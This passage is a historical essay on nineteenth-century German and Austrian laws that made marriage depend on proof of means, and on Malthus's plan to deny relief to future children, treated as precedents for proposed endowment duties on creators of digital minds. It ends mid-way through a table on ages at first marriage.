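# Marriage laws requiring proof of means and Malthus's poor-relief plan as precedents for endowment duties

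## Three ways to make having children depend on resources

For much of the nineteenth century, couples in many German states and parts of Austria needed the local authority's consent to marry, and they usually got it only by proving that they could support a family. This requirement was called *politischer Ehekonsens*, or a marriage permission rule. England had no such law, and Thomas Robert Malthus, the clergyman and economist who wrote *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), proposed leaving marriage free there but refusing public relief to the children of future marriages. Both schemes tied having children to resources, but neither set any resources aside for the children. An endowment duty would do so by requiring whoever creates a new mind to first provide what it will live on. Philosophers have raised the idea in connection with digital minds, which run on computers, can be copied,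 and may have interests of their own.

### Who paid for a poor family

In Württemberg, a kingdom in south-west Germany, each commune (a self-governing village or town) paid for poor relief and owed it only to its own members. Membership, called home right (*Heimatrecht*), gave people the right to live in the commune and to receive its help in poverty. People normally acquired it by birth, as Lipp explains in *Das Zwangszölibat der Mittellosen* ("The Forced Celibacy of Those Without Means"). A village could therefore still owe relief to a labourer who had left it years earlier for a factory town.

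An outsider could buy admission to a town or commune. Around the middle of the century, the town of Esslingen charged 1,000 to 1,500 gulden, and even a smaller commune charged 600. Workers who had moved to such places earned 180 to 250 gulden a year, so the Esslingen price was roughly four to eight years' wages. Each child raised the price by a tenth, which suggests that councils saw a newcomer's children as probable claims on the relief fund.

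Communes also tried to pass such claims on to one another. Lipp reports that the larger towns expelled poor unmarried women from elsewhere as soon as they became pregnant, so that their home communes would have to care for them. One commune refused to let Antonia Wittel, a tailor's daughter, marry, and later paid for her to emigrate to America. She had three children, and the council was glad to see her leave because she was likely to end up in the poorhouse.

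The English counterpart of the commune was the parish. It raised a local tax, the poor rate, to pay relief to people who had a legal settlement there, a status roughly equivalent to home right. *Accounting for illegitimacy*, a study of parish politics in the eighteenth century, describes an expected birth outside marriage as especially troubling for parishes because of its possible effect on the poor rates. The study treats unmarried motherhood, pauper marriages and settlement as connected parish concerns. Hindle (1998), in *The Problem of Pauper Marriage in Seventeenth-Century England*, places the same worry a century earlier.

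Ebhausen, a village in the Württemberg Black Forest, had about 1,000 inhabitants in 1800. The councillors who judged marriage applications there must often have been among the taxpayers who would have to support a couple's children if the couple could not. Guinnane and Ogilvie (2013) write in *A Two-Tiered Demographic System*, a study of Ebhausen and two other Württemberg communities, that local elites kept marriage and settlement from people they saw as "high welfare risks or otherwise undesirable fellow-citizens". Councils considered conduct as well as money, and a reputation for loose living or extravagance could lead them to reject an application. The cost of relief explains much of their interest in who married, but probably not all of it.

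### Hunger, growth and the return of the marriage limits

German states restricted marriage in the eighteenth century, then dropped the restrictions after 1800 in a first round of liberal reform. According to Lipp, the hunger of 1816 and 1817 and the mass poverty that followed brought them back in many places. Population was growing fast. Württemberg went from about 640,000 people in 1797 to 1.7 million in 1849, though some of that increase came from the considerable territory it gained around 1806. Ebhausen grew from about 1,000 to 1,600 in the first half of the nineteenth century. Work did not keep pace. Few families farmed enough land to live on, the wars of the 1790s had badly hurt the worsted cloth trade, and factories first appeared in the 1830s but spread only much later. Meanwhile, a new group of wage labourers had left their home communes to find work, and employers could dismiss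 them at any time. The communes would have to pay for their relief if that happened, so they pressed for the marriage limits to return, hoping to spend less. Karl Braun, a political economist who wanted the limits abolished, mocked this attitude in the 1860s as "overpopulation-anxiety fever".

Guinnane and Ogilvie describe a more continuous history. In the Württemberg communities they studied, councils had long decided who could marry and settle, and after 1800 the state increasingly formalised and enforced this existing control.

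### The preventive check

Malthus divided the forces that hold a population down into those that raise deaths, such as famine and disease, and those that lower births. He called the second kind the preventive check, by which he meant mainly marrying late or not at all. The communes were trying to strengthen this check.

In most European populations before the nineteenth century, few births happened outside marriage, and couples did little to limit births within it. The number of children a woman bore therefore depended mainly on whether she married and at what age. The historian E. A. Wrigley, whom Hindle quotes, called marriage "the hinge" on which the English demographic system turned.

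People in much of western Europe married late without a law requiring it. Dennison and Ogilvie (2013), in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, pooled figures from 175 publications on historical populations. For the nineteenth century, women's average age at first marriage was 26.9 in the German studies and 24.4 in the English ones. These are averages over local studies of very uneven size, and the gap between them has many possible causes besides the law. Late marriage in general is usually explained by the custom that a couple should wait until they could set up and support their own household. In England, neighbours could disapprove of a couple who did not wait. Württemberg's permission rule gave the custom "legal teeth", as Guinnane and Ogilvie put it, because the council could stop such a couple from marrying.

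The English check may already have been fading when Malthus wrote. Dennison and Ogilvie cite several analyses in which it had weakened or vanished by about 1750, so that births no longer fell much in bad years. They also cite work with less aggregated data that found a stronger response in early modern England, so the question remains open.

### Permission, refusal of support, and endowment

A marriage permission rule is a form of prior permission. Before the wedding, an authority examines the couple's means and either allows or refuses the marriage. The couple keeps the savings it presents as proof and may spend them right after the wedding. The rule affects childbearing only indirectly, because it licenses marriage.

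Malthus's plan is a case of withheld support, a rule that leaves people free to have children but denies public aid for children born after notice has been given. The authority doesn't examine the parents. After giving notice, it does nothing until a family asks for help, which it then refuses. Here too no money is transferred, but liability changes. A cost that taxpayers would have borne stays with the parents, or with private charity if there is any, or else the child goes without.

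An endowment duty requires whoever creates a new person to transfer resources to that person beforehand, or to place them in trust for that person's support. None of the money goes to the public purse. Esslingen's fee for home right, like an endowment duty, rose with each child, but it paid for membership of the town and set nothing aside in a child's name.

Shulman and Bostrom come closest to stating the duty, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They argue that societies would then surely limit reproduction, and that one way would be to make prospective parents "post a bond adequate to meet the needs of offspring" before creating them. They mention the bond in half a sentence, with quota-based permits as the alternative, and do not work out the details.

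The case is more plausible for minds that can be copied, because software copies quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a basic income open to every digital mind could soon cost more than a state can pay. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) infer that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run.

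An endowment duty differs from prior permission in who holds the money after the birth. Prior permission leaves it with the parents, who may spend it, while an endowment duty transfers it to the child or a trustee. The two are easy to confuse because both apply before the child exists and both stop people who have too little from having children.

### One couple under each rule

Anna and Jakob are an invented couple. She is a maidservant, he is a mason without his own workshop, and together they have 200 gulden.

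Under a marriage permission rule, Anna and Jakob apply to the council of Jakob's village. The council considers their 200 gulden, his trade and the couple's reputation, and refuses. (The sum is realistic. Lipp reports that in 1858 the council of Kiebingen turned down a maidservant without property and a mason who had 100 gulden in land and 95 in cash.) Anna and Jakob keep their savings and stay single. If they had owned 1,000 gulden, the council might have approved, and the permission would have covered any number of children without requiring the couple to spend any of the money on them.

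In an English parish that has adopted withheld support, Anna and Jakob marry when they please. They have a child, and the rule has no effect while Jakob is in work. Two years later he falls from a scaffold and cannot earn. The family applies to the parish, which refuses relief for the child because the child was born after the notice. The ratepayers save the cost of the child's keep, which Anna and Jakob must pay out of whatever is left of the 200 gulden.

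Under an endowment duty, someone has to decide how much money a child needs. Say that a child costs 30 gulden a year until the age of 14, or 420 gulden ignoring interest. Anna and Jakob are 220 short and may not have a child until they find the rest. The money can come from anyone, including a grandparent or an employer, and the authority doesn't consider Jakob's trade or Anna's reputation. Once they have paid the 420 gulden, they can't take it back. If Jakob falls from the scaffold, the trustee goes on paying for the child's keep. A second child would require another 420 gulden.

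The rules also differ in how they treat a child born in spite of them. If Anna has a child after the council's refusal, the child is illegitimate, but her home commune must still provide relief, which is why towns were so quick to send pregnant outsiders home. Under a rule that withholds support, the same child is refused relief. An endowment duty, as defined so far, requires parents to pay first but doesn't specify who provides for a child whose parents did not.

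### Measuring births outside marriage

Much of the historical evidence concerns births outside marriage, which historians measure in two ways with easily confused names. The illegitimacy ratio is the share of all births that are outside marriage. The illegitimacy rate is the number of births outside marriage per thousand unmarried women of childbearing age.

A marriage law can raise the ratio, the share of all births that are outside marriage, without changing the rate at which unmarried women have children. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 unmarried women of childbearing age have 20 children in a year and married women have 180, so the rate is 20 per thousand and the ratio is 10 per cent. Then a new law keeps 200 more women single. If unmarried women go on having children as often as before, the 1,200 of them now have 24, and the rate is still 20 per thousand. But births within marriage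 fall, say to 120, so the ratio rises to nearly 17 per cent. It rises partly because more women are single and partly because there are fewer births within marriage.

The terms used in the sources do not reliably distinguish illegitimacy rates from ratios. Lipp gives an *Unehelichenrate*, literally an illegitimacy rate, of 12.9 per cent for Württemberg in 1850, but this figure is a ratio because it measures illegitimate births as a share of all births.

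## What German and Austrian couples had to prove before marrying

States with a marriage permission rule differed over who decided, what counted as sufficient means and how long the rule lasted.

| Territory | Rule in the nineteenth century | End of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Württemberg | Law of 1833, tightened in 1852, eased from 1862 | 1 January 1871 |
| Bavaria | Laws of 1825 and 1834, reformed in 1868 | Largely 1868, remnants until 1916 |
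| Baden | Permission required | 1860s |
| Hanover, Mecklenburg | Permission required | 1868 |
| Hesse | Permission required | Between 1868 and 1871 |
| Prussia | No general rule | – |
| Lower Austria | Consent of the lord until 1848, then of state officials | 1868 |
| Tyrol and Vorarlberg | Court decree of 1820 | About 1920 (1921 in Tyrol) |

### Württemberg's law, 1833 to 1871

In 1833 Württemberg passed a law on communal citizenship that brought back the marriage limits it had dropped after 1800. The law divided a commune's residents into three classes: active citizens, who paid taxes and could vote; *Beisitzer* (roughly, co-residents), who had some civic rights; and outsiders, who were everyone else.

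The kingdom tightened the rule in 1852, this time largely out of moral alarm. Lipp reports that middle-class complaints about loose living and births outside marriage grew louder after the revolution of 1848. The Inner Mission, a Protestant reform movement that sought to improve working-class morals, demanded first of all stricter marriage limits and harsher penalties for fornication, along with close regulation of church fairs and dances. The laws and decrees of 1852 reflected these demands. In March 1853, the democratic deputy Moritz Mohl argued in the Württemberg chamber that the state would reduce births outside marriage far more effectively by making it easier to earn a living and lifting restrictions on marriage and settlement.

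Official opinion moved slowly towards Mohl's view. Guinnane and Ogilvie date the first easing of the restrictions to 1862, and Württemberg abolished its guilds in 1864. In January 1865 the kingdom's workers' associations petitioned the king to end the marriage limits, which they said curtailed a natural right and denied workers equal standing as citizens.

German unification ended the permission rule in Württemberg, where a law that the North German Confederation had passed in 1868 took effect on 1 January 1871. Guinnane and Ogilvie give the year as 1870 and Lipp as 1871. The dates are compatible, because the treaties that brought Württemberg into the new state date from November 1870. After the rule ended, the average age at marriage jumped for two years across Württemberg, as couples who had waited more than 20 years finally married, some of them aged 40 or 50 and with many children.

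### How a council judged an application

A couple in Württemberg had to apply to the commune's council and show a "sufficient livelihood" (*ausreichender Nahrungsstand*). Under the law, this could be an independent trade, an independent farm, or a certain amount of cash or capital. In the three communities that Guinnane and Ogilvie studied, applicants usually qualified by inheriting land, becoming a guild master, or finding another secure position in an economy where few new ones opened up.

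Most of these routes depended on other people. A farmer's son had to wait for his parents to hand over the farm. Until 1864 a journeyman needed a guild to admit him as a master before he could show the council that he had a trade of his own, and the guilds had their own reasons for limiting the number of masters. Someone without land or a mastership could still save, but only from a servant's or labourer's pay.

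Wages alone, however good, did not count as a sufficient livelihood. The councils worried mainly that an employer could dismiss a worker at any time. They also distrusted how factory workers lived. Councillors suspected these workers, who handled more cash than servants or journeymen, of a taste for luxury. Most servants and journeymen still slept in their employer's home, where they could be supervised. Lipp adds a political reason. Württemberg's liberals came from the propertied and educated middle class, and they thought a responsible citizen owned property and worked for himself. They wanted to free society from feudal restrictions, yet many were content to restrict the lower classes.

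The test therefore depended more on the kind of income than on its size. A factory worker who earned 250 gulden a year failed if he had no savings, while a village craftsman who earned less could pass because he owned his workshop.

The council then looked at conduct, partly for financial reasons. It could turn down people who did not manage their money carefully, presumably because it doubted their savings would last. But the check also let councillors punish behaviour they disliked.

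Men had to be at least 25 to marry. Wealthier citizens could get an exemption, so the rule mostly delayed men with little property.

If the council refused a couple, they could appeal to the authority above it, which had the power to overrule the council. But an appeal might take many months, and the couple remained unmarried in the meantime.

### What it cost to belong somewhere else

Workers who had left home faced a further obstacle, because the factory town owed them nothing and did not have to let them settle. Home right in Esslingen cost 1,000 to 1,500 gulden, or four to eight years' wages. A worker who saved a fifth of his earnings would have needed 20 years to reach the lowest price on 250 gulden a year, the top of Lipp's wage range, and almost 42 years to reach the highest on 180. At the same rate, he would have needed 12 to 17 years to save the 600 gulden that a smaller commune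 charged.

Marrying someone who already belonged to the commune was a much cheaper way to gain home right. Lipp argues that the restrictions of 1833 and 1852 were meant to control and prevent this. If she is right, they also protected the price of home right, since free marriage would have let newcomers avoid the fee.

### Magdalene Schneider and Wendelin Raidt

Magdalene Schneider, a maidservant from Kiebingen, a village near Rottenburg, and Wendelin Raidt, a mason from neighbouring Bühl, had been engaged for a long time when she became pregnant. In December 1858 she applied to the Kiebingen council for permission to marry him, and the council turned them down.

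Schneider had no property, and Raidt's land and cash together came to about one year's pay for a factory worker. The council decided that this was too little and refused. Six months later Schneider gave birth to a daughter, and the authorities punished her with two days' arrest for the illegitimate birth.

The couple then applied to Raidt's home commune, which also refused. They appealed to the higher authority and received permission after two years. By then Schneider had given birth to a second child outside marriage.

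The couple were already expecting their first child when the Kiebingen council considered their application. Refusing it could only make that child illegitimate, and did not stop the couple from having another. Lipp uses the case to show that the law itself sometimes produced illegitimate children, and it is a good example.

The higher authority's decision is harder to interpret. It may have read the law less strictly than the two councils did, or have given weight to the two children. Unlike a commune, it would not have to pay for the family's relief if they became poor. One successful appeal can't show how often couples won, and many must have lacked the persistence or the money to take an appeal that far.

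### Policing couples who stayed together

Couples who were refused permission to marry often lived together anyway or kept seeing each other. Württemberg punished sex outside marriage with arrest and fines, and cohabitation (*Konkubinat*) with up to several months in prison. The number of these offences still rose steadily in the middle of the century.

The Esslingen police pursued Jacob Gerber, a stonecutter from Kuppingen, for eighteen years. He lived with Pauline Maier and had several children with her, whom he said he supported as a father should. The Esslingen council had rejected the couple's application to marry because Gerber was not a native of the town and had no property. In 1846 he begged the council to let them marry and not to part him from his three children, whom he called "forsaken orphans". He wrote that the police had repeatedly fetched him merely for sleeping in a separate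 room of the house where Maier lived.

If Gerber was telling the truth, he was working and supporting his children, which is what the marriage rule was supposed to ensure. Driving him out of the house made it harder for him to keep supporting them. It could even cause the claim on poor relief that the council feared, although another commune would have had to pay if the family's home right lay elsewhere.

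The jurist Friedrich Thudichum described a similar couple in 1866, in a book that attacked the marriage restrictions. Between 1850 and 1865 the authorities refused them permission to marry several times, and every year the police came to the house and punished them for fornication and for what the law called "scandalous" visiting. In all, they served 41 days under arrest and paid 20 gulden in costs, more than a month's pay for a factory worker. The woman belonged to another commune, and the police twice took her back there by force. The couple stayed together and had five children.

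Communes could also expel people who did not belong to them. Lipp writes that a quarter of expulsions between 1853 and 1862 were for simple fornication, another quarter for loose living, and about 5 per cent for cohabitation. The counts in her footnote give slightly lower shares. Of 2,634 people expelled, 613 (23.3 per cent) had to leave for fornication, 619 (23.5 per cent) for doubtful conduct and 98 (3.7 per cent) for cohabitation. These three groups make up 50.5 per cent of the total, so her statement that most expulsions had to do with morals is only just correct.

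It also depends on the vaguest of these grounds, "doubtful conduct", which meant a bad official character reference and could have reflected drinking or idleness as well as sexual behaviour. Fornication and cohabitation alone account for 27 per cent of the expulsions. Some people in those two groups may never have asked to marry, so the figures measure the policing of unmarried sex in general, not only of refused couples.

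### Bavaria, and what lasted until 1916

Bavaria dealt with settlement and marriage in a single law, so a couple who wanted to marry also had to qualify to settle. *Der Begriff Heimat in den Verordnungen des Königreichs Bayern* (2018), a guide to the kingdom's rules on home right, lists the main acts: a law on home right and another on settlement and marriage, both of 11 September 1825; a revised law of 1834; and a law on home right, marriage and residence of 16 April 1868.

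Historians usually regard the 1834 revision as the severe one. It let communes veto applicants who had only their wages to live on. These couples were worse off than those in Württemberg, where a higher authority could overrule the council. The 1868 reform removed this broad power. Couples still needed an official certificate before the wedding, but their commune could object only on limited grounds.

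Some sources date the end of the Bavarian restrictions to 1868 and others to 1916, while Lipp lists Bavaria with Württemberg and Hesse among the states where they ended in 1871. A complete repeal in 1871 is very unlikely. Reger published the Bavarian law with its later amendments in 1884, in *Das Gesetz über Heimat, Verehelichung und Aufenthalt vom 16. April 1868*, and a 151-page edition of an act repealed thirteen years earlier would have found few buyers. Bavaria had also kept control of home right and settlement when it joined the German Empire, so the North German marriage law did not apply there as it did in Württemberg.

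The other two dates mark the reform and the final repeal. In 1868 Bavaria removed most of the barriers to marriage for poor couples. The certificate and the commune's limited right to object remained until 1916, when Bavaria gave up home right and adopted the imperial system of poor relief, which was based on where people lived. For comparisons of marriages or births before and after the restrictions, the Bavarian break therefore comes in 1868, because using 1916 would count almost five decades of fairly free marriage as years of restriction.

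### The other German states and the law of 1868

Lipp says couples also needed official permission to marry in Hohenzollern, Hesse, Hanover and Mecklenburg. Baden, Württemberg's western neighbour, kept the rule until the 1860s, and Guinnane and Ogilvie describe conditions there as similar to Württemberg's in many ways.

Prussian subjects could generally marry and settle without proving their means, although special groups such as army officers had to lodge a marriage deposit. Lipp uses the province of West Prussia as her example of free marriage. Prussia dominated the North German Confederation, the federal state founded after the war of 1866, which extended this freedom to its other members in two steps.

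The first was the settlement law of 1 November 1867, which let people move from one member state to another without serious disadvantage, according to *Gesetz zur Freizügigkeit* in German History in Documents and Images. Previously, applicants had to prove their means, and communes often refused them simply by calling them needy. Under the new law, a commune could turn a newcomer away only if it could prove that he was unable to support himself and his family.

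The second step, on 4 May 1868, left no such test for marriage. Under the *Gesetz über die Aufhebung der polizeilichen Beschränkungen der Eheschließung*, published in the Bundes-Gesetzblatt des Norddeutschen Bundes, citizens of the Confederation could marry and set up a household without belonging to a commune or having the consent of a commune or manorial lord. Ending the need for a lord's consent mattered most in Mecklenburg, where large landowners decided whether a labourer could settle on their estates.

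Together, the two laws separated the right to marry from poor relief, which Württemberg and Bavaria had linked. A commune could still protect its relief fund against some newcomers, but no longer by forbidding a marriage.

### Lower Austria

In the Austrian lands, manorial lords first held the power to refuse a marriage. Maria Theresa abolished their right of consent in 1765, but lords in Lower Austria, the province around Vienna, kept exercising it until 1848 (Langer-Ostrawsky and Lanzinger 2021, *Ehe, Familie und Verwandtschaft*). As in Württemberg, the purpose was to keep poor families from depending on local relief. The Austrian Civil Code of 1811 also recognised a lack of necessary income as a lawful reason for withholding consent to a marriage.

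Lower Austrian lords seem to have used their power over marriages rather mildly. In January 1824 the lordship of Ruppersthal readily let Johann Wimmer, a lodger, marry Anna Maria Schneller, a lodger's daughter. Karl Kalchgruber, who made velvet ribbons and worked as a day labourer, married in 1822 and wrote in his diary that he and his wife had both been poor. He was 20 and she was 22, so as minors they needed their parents' consent, but he recorded no trouble getting the lord's. Both couples would have had difficulty getting permission from a Württemberg council.

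These examples come from chance samples, so they can't establish how often lords refused. The historian Helmuth Feigl found hardly any complaints about refusals and concluded that consent was a formality for people who had their own house, though lords did try to stop marriages between villagers and townspeople who had neither a dwelling nor enough money. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence, since the people most likely to be refused were the least able to pay for a petition. Some couples evidently expected to be refused. In 1823 prosecutors charged two unlicensed scribes, Georg Träger and Andreas Taut, with writing dozens of marriage consents for couples in a Vienna parish that gave false details about their housing and status.

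In 1820 Leopold Manschein, who was blind and poor, asked for permission to marry Elisabeth Schmid and was refused. He appealed to the district office and lost, then to the provincial government and won. His home town, Maissau, took the matter to the Court Chancellery in Vienna, which decided against the marriage. The couple travelled to Breslau, in Prussian Silesia, and married there without permission. After their return they had to have the marriage regularised because no one had read the banns, but it remained valid.

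A couple in Württemberg would have found such a journey harder. Ogilvie, Küpker and Maegraith report in *Community Characteristics and Demographic Development* that the kingdom's three German neighbours after 1806 (Bavaria, Baden and Hohenzollern) all required permission to marry.

The Austrian authorities also tried to stop couples from living together unmarried. In 1818 they called for strict measures against cohabitation, in 1821 they directed attention to the lower classes, and in 1825 they ordered officials to separate such couples as soon as they began living together. Langer-Ostrawsky and Lanzinger doubt that officials enforced these orders everywhere. One couple in the market town of Raabs needed a dispensation to marry because the woman was a cousin of the man's first wife. The bishop refused it, although the provincial government disagreed with him, and the couple lived unmarried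 in the same house for about thirty years.

### The Austrian repeal

When manorial rule ended in 1848, state officials took over the decision. From 1850 they had to take account of what the man's home commune thought of the match. Under Austrian home-right law as it stood later in the century, a wife acquired her husband's home right, while a child born outside marriage acquired its mother's. A wedding could therefore move responsibility for a woman and all her future children from her commune to her husband's, which gave his commune a financial reason to oppose the marriage and hers a financial reason to welcome it.

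In 1852 the governors of Bohemia and Lombardy opposed requiring official consent to marry, while the governor of Lower Austria thought it necessary. When abolition was debated in 1864, Leopold Mende, a lawyer and deputy from Lower Austria, proposed replacing official consent with a right for communes to object on moral and economic grounds. His proposal failed, though Bavaria adopted a similar one in 1868. Supporters of abolition pointed out that couples had to pay for petitions, supporting papers and official stamps.

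Sources date the repeal to either 1867 or 1868, and for Lower Austria the later year is certain. *Eheangelegenheiten und Matrikenführung*, a report by Vienna's city administration, dates the provincial law to 20 September 1868. The city received 4,889 applications for consent in 1867 and 4,223 in 1868, so the rule was still in daily use when the province abolished it. Sumnall (2020), in *The Social and Legal Reception of Illegitimate Births in the Gurk Valley*, also uses 1868 for Austria as a whole. Lower Austria repealed the rule by provincial law, so other provinces may have acted on other dates, which could explain why some sources give 1867.

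Austria's repeal of September 1868 is easy to confuse with the act of 25 May that year, which returned Catholic marriages from church law to the Civil Code and secular courts. The May act did not concern a couple's means. Even after the repeal, many men still liable for conscription needed special permission to marry under a military service act of December 1868.

### Tyrol and Vorarlberg

Langer-Ostrawsky and Lanzinger list Tyrol, Vorarlberg and Salzburg as exceptions to the repeal of 1868. Tyrol's marriage rule rested on a court decree of 1820 and applied to the lower classes. According to Mantl's *Heiratsverhalten und “Familienpolitik” in Tirol (1820-1920)*, Tyrol kept the rule until 1921 and applied it with unusual severity even in the second half of the nineteenth century.

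Couples in Tyrol applied first to the commune. If it refused, they could appeal to the district office and, if that failed, to the governor's office for Tyrol and Vorarlberg. The commune could also ask the governor to stop a marriage that the district office had approved but the commune considered contrary to its interests. Couples therefore could not be sure of a favourable decision until the time for appeals had passed or the governor had ruled.

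Before a final ruling, officials asked about the applicants' occupation and their position in it, whether they could expect a pension, what they earned and owned, and whether they had received poor relief. They also asked about their morals and reputation. The questions about pensions and position suggest that a wage earner could pass if the job looked permanent, which Württemberg's law did not allow. In a later article, Mantl reports that some applicants had to bring a certificate from their employer swearing that the job was long-term.

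The historian Mantl converts family incomes into grain to judge whether applicants could have supported a family. A family of five needed the equivalent of eight to ten kilograms of rye a day. At Innsbruck market prices in the 1860s, that cost 90 to 100 kreuzer a day, or about 330 to 365 Austrian gulden a year (at 100 kreuzer to the gulden). The communes themselves did not apply a fixed sum of this kind.

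Between 1860 and 1870 the governor's office handled 1,692 appeals from couples whom communes and district offices had refused. That averages more than 150 a year in a thinly populated mountain region, so the procedure was not a formality.

Tyrolean and Vorarlberg politicians defended the rule as a protection against overpopulation and poverty, which they blamed on a rise in lower-class marriages since the start of industrialisation. Mantl writes that Malthus's ideas supported the policy at a crucial moment but were not its origin. The Catholic Church at first refused to take part because canon law does not treat poverty as a bar to marriage. Church and state came to agree only from the end of the eighteenth century. From the parliamentary debates, some 2,000 council decisions and the appeals, Mantl concludes that the rule did more to keep marriage unequal and preserve the social order than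 to attack the causes of poverty.

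## How many marriages the rules prevented

The permission rule delayed Magdalene Schneider and Wendelin Raidt's marriage by at least two years. It is harder to establish whether the rule changed marriage across a whole kingdom. Historians have argued about whether the marriage rules were purely symbolic or were what economists call a binding constraint, meaning that people would have acted differently without them. A rule can be purely symbolic because nobody enforces it or because people would have done the same anyway.

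### The case for a weak effect

The historian Klaus-Jürgen Matz, whose 1980 book covers the restrictions in the south German states, doubted that they worked. Guinnane and Ogilvie report his reason, which was that the authorities had rejected only about 6 per cent of the applications he analysed. Lipp gives a similar figure for Württemberg, where she says the bans prevented 6 to 8 per cent of marriages. She reports that the number of marriages there fell by about 2 per cent between 1833 and 1850, a small drop for a law that excluded most people who lived on wages. The population was growing, so marriages per head probably fell by more, but Lipp notes that marriage also responds to economic crises.

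Sylvia Schraut studied Esslingen and concluded that the legal obstacles to marriage had little effect there. The case of Jacob Gerber, a stonecutter whom the Esslingen police pursued for eighteen years, is evidence against her conclusion, but one case can't settle the question for the whole town.

Jürgen Schlumbohm argues more broadly that pre-modern states, especially the German-speaking ones, did not enforce most of their laws and that ordinary people did not obey them. He borrows Michel Foucault's idea of a "theatre state", which passes laws mainly to display its sovereignty. His article is about the early modern state, however, and nineteenth-century Württemberg fits the description badly. Its communes expelled hundreds of people for fornication and cohabitation, which suggests that the laws were not mainly for display.

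Josef Ehmer suggested that the restrictions may have been better at controlling the lower classes than at changing how many people married. His suggestion is easier to reconcile with the police records. A council could make life miserable for the couples it refused without refusing enough of them to affect the kingdom's marriage figures.

The rule does seem to have failed in parts of Austria. The Habsburg monarchy introduced its consent rule in 1820 to deal with poverty in cities such as Vienna and Prague. According to *The House as a Demographic Factor?* (Lanzinger 2003), it achieved little there, probably because the cities could not administer it and couples found too many loopholes.

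### Why refusals are a poor measure

Matz also used administrative reports from Württemberg to calculate prevented marriages as a percentage of permitted ones. In Stuttgart the figure was 0.35 per cent, or one prevented marriage for about every 286 permitted. In some rural districts it was over 9 per cent, or one for every eleven.

Guinnane and Ogilvie say that large cities enforced the rule less strictly, but part of the gap between the capital and the countryside may come from where people applied. A maid who worked in Stuttgart but had her home right in a village would normally have applied to the village, so a refusal would have been counted in the rural district even though it affected someone working in the capital.

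The number of refusals can overstate the number of marriages prevented. Schneider and Raidt received two refusals, one from each home commune, before they married. Other couples moved to a place more willing to let them marry. Guinnane and Ogilvie point out that nobody knows how many of the refusals in Matz's 9 per cent were for second attempts, or how many of the couples later succeeded.

Counts of refusals can also understate how many marriages the rules prevented, because some couples never applied. In 1861 a liberal official in Württemberg wrote that some people who wanted to marry did not dare to bring a request before the council, so the law must have stopped more marriages than the refusals showed. Guinnane and Ogilvie think this deterrent effect was probably the most important gap in the figures.

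Two invented communes, each with 100 couples who want to marry, show how misleading a count of refusals can be. In the first, everyone knows what the council requires. Thirty couples know they would fail and don't apply. The other 70 apply, and the council refuses four of them. The refusal rate is under 6 per cent, but the rule has prevented 34 marriages. In the second commune the council is unpredictable, so all 100 couples apply, and it refuses 20. Fifteen of these apply again and succeed. The council has refused 20 out of 115 applications, or 17 per cent, but it has prevented only five marriages. We should therefore expect a low refusal rate both when nobody enforces a rule and when a rule is strict but everyone understands it.

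Better records remove only some of these problems. For the Tyrolean councils of Hall, Kitzbühel and Brixen, Mantl avoided double counting by including only the final decision when a couple had applied more than once. But so many people moved in and out of Kitzbühel that fewer than a tenth of those who married there appear in its records of applications, so the records are a poor guide to who eventually married.

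### What happened when the rule ended

Another way to test whether the rule prevented marriages is to look at what happened when governments abolished it. Marriages should have risen quickly if the rule had been preventing them, and should not have changed if it had been only symbolic.

The demographer John Knodel took this approach in *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* (1967), using census data from around the time of repeal to compare states that still had restrictions with states where marriage was already free. Economists now call this difference-in-differences. Suppose marriages rise by 20 per cent in a state that repeals the rule, and by 10 per cent over the same years in a state that had no such rule. A good harvest or the end of a war should affect both states, so only the extra 10 percentage points count as the effect of repeal. Knodel concluded that the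 laws had held marriage down but had done much less to limit births.

His comparison covers much of Germany, but it treats each state as a unit. Württemberg's figures therefore average Stuttgart, where the authorities stopped hardly anyone, with much stricter villages. In 1852 about two thirds of Germans lived in places with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, so state averages leave out much of what happened. The comparison also measures the effect of the rule only in its last years.

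Guinnane and Ogilvie studied three such places: Wildberg and Ebhausen in the Black Forest, and Auingen, about 80 kilometres away on the Swabian Jura. They counted the weddings in the parish registers and compared each community before and after repeal, so that differences between places could not distort the result. All three had a marriage boom, after which the yearly number of weddings fell back to about its earlier level.

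The number of weddings rose after repeal and then returned to normal, which suggests that a backlog had built up of people who wanted to marry but could not, and that it cleared within a few years. If repeal had made people in general keener to marry, the number should have stayed high. Further evidence of a backlog comes from Württemberg as a whole, where some of the couples who married in 1871 and 1872 had waited for more than 20 years.

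In the published version of their study, Guinnane and Ogilvie add a rough statistical test. For each community, they estimated the number of weddings expected each year from the previous two years and a smooth long-term trend, then looked for years between 1860 and 1880 that departed from it. In Wildberg and Ebhausen, weddings ran well above the expected number from the early 1860s to the late 1870s. The boom was weaker in Auingen, and the test result there was less clear, partly because Auingen had already had a small boom in the 1840s. Guinnane and Ogilvie do not regard this method as the proper way to test the rule, and want to follow individuals' chances of marrying instead.

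They offer several possible reasons for the difference, including looser enforcement in Auingen, other opportunities for people who could not marry there, and a different local economy after repeal. Their figures on people who died at 50 or older suggest that Auingen may also have had a smaller backlog. Among women in this group who died between 1875 and 1899, 98 per cent in Auingen had married, compared with 80 per cent in Ebhausen and 70 per cent in Wildberg. Most of these women were of marrying age while the rule was in force. But the figures leave out everyone who moved away, and unmarried women may have had less reason to stay in a farming village.

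The excess of weddings also began about ten years before the rule ended, which fits the way it was weakened in stages. Württemberg first eased the restrictions in 1862, and the ministers whom the new king, Karl I, appointed after 1864 used their influence to weaken them further while they were still law. By 1870 some of the backlog had probably cleared, so comparing the years just before and just after the final repeal would probably understate the rule's effect in the 1850s, when it was strictest.

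### Whether people married later

Couples might be expected to marry later under a rule that made them prove their means, and earlier after its repeal. Lipp found what looks like such a delay in one Württemberg village, where maidservants and the daughters of labourers and craftsmen married at 29, while women from the richest farming families married at 25. Most labourers and small craftsmen did not marry until they were 30 or 31. She takes this as a sign that poorer couples had to save for longer.

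Guinnane and Ogilvie are less sure that waiting helped. In their view, being five years older would not put a man in line for a guild mastership if he wasn't already, and someone with no prospect of a farm or workshop might as well leave. The two views apply to different people. Württemberg's law also accepted a sufficient sum of cash, so waiting made sense for a journeyman who could save towards it but did little for a labourer who could not.

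The averages for the three communities don't settle the matter.

| Mean age at first marriage | 1825–1849 | 1850–1874 | 1875–1899 |
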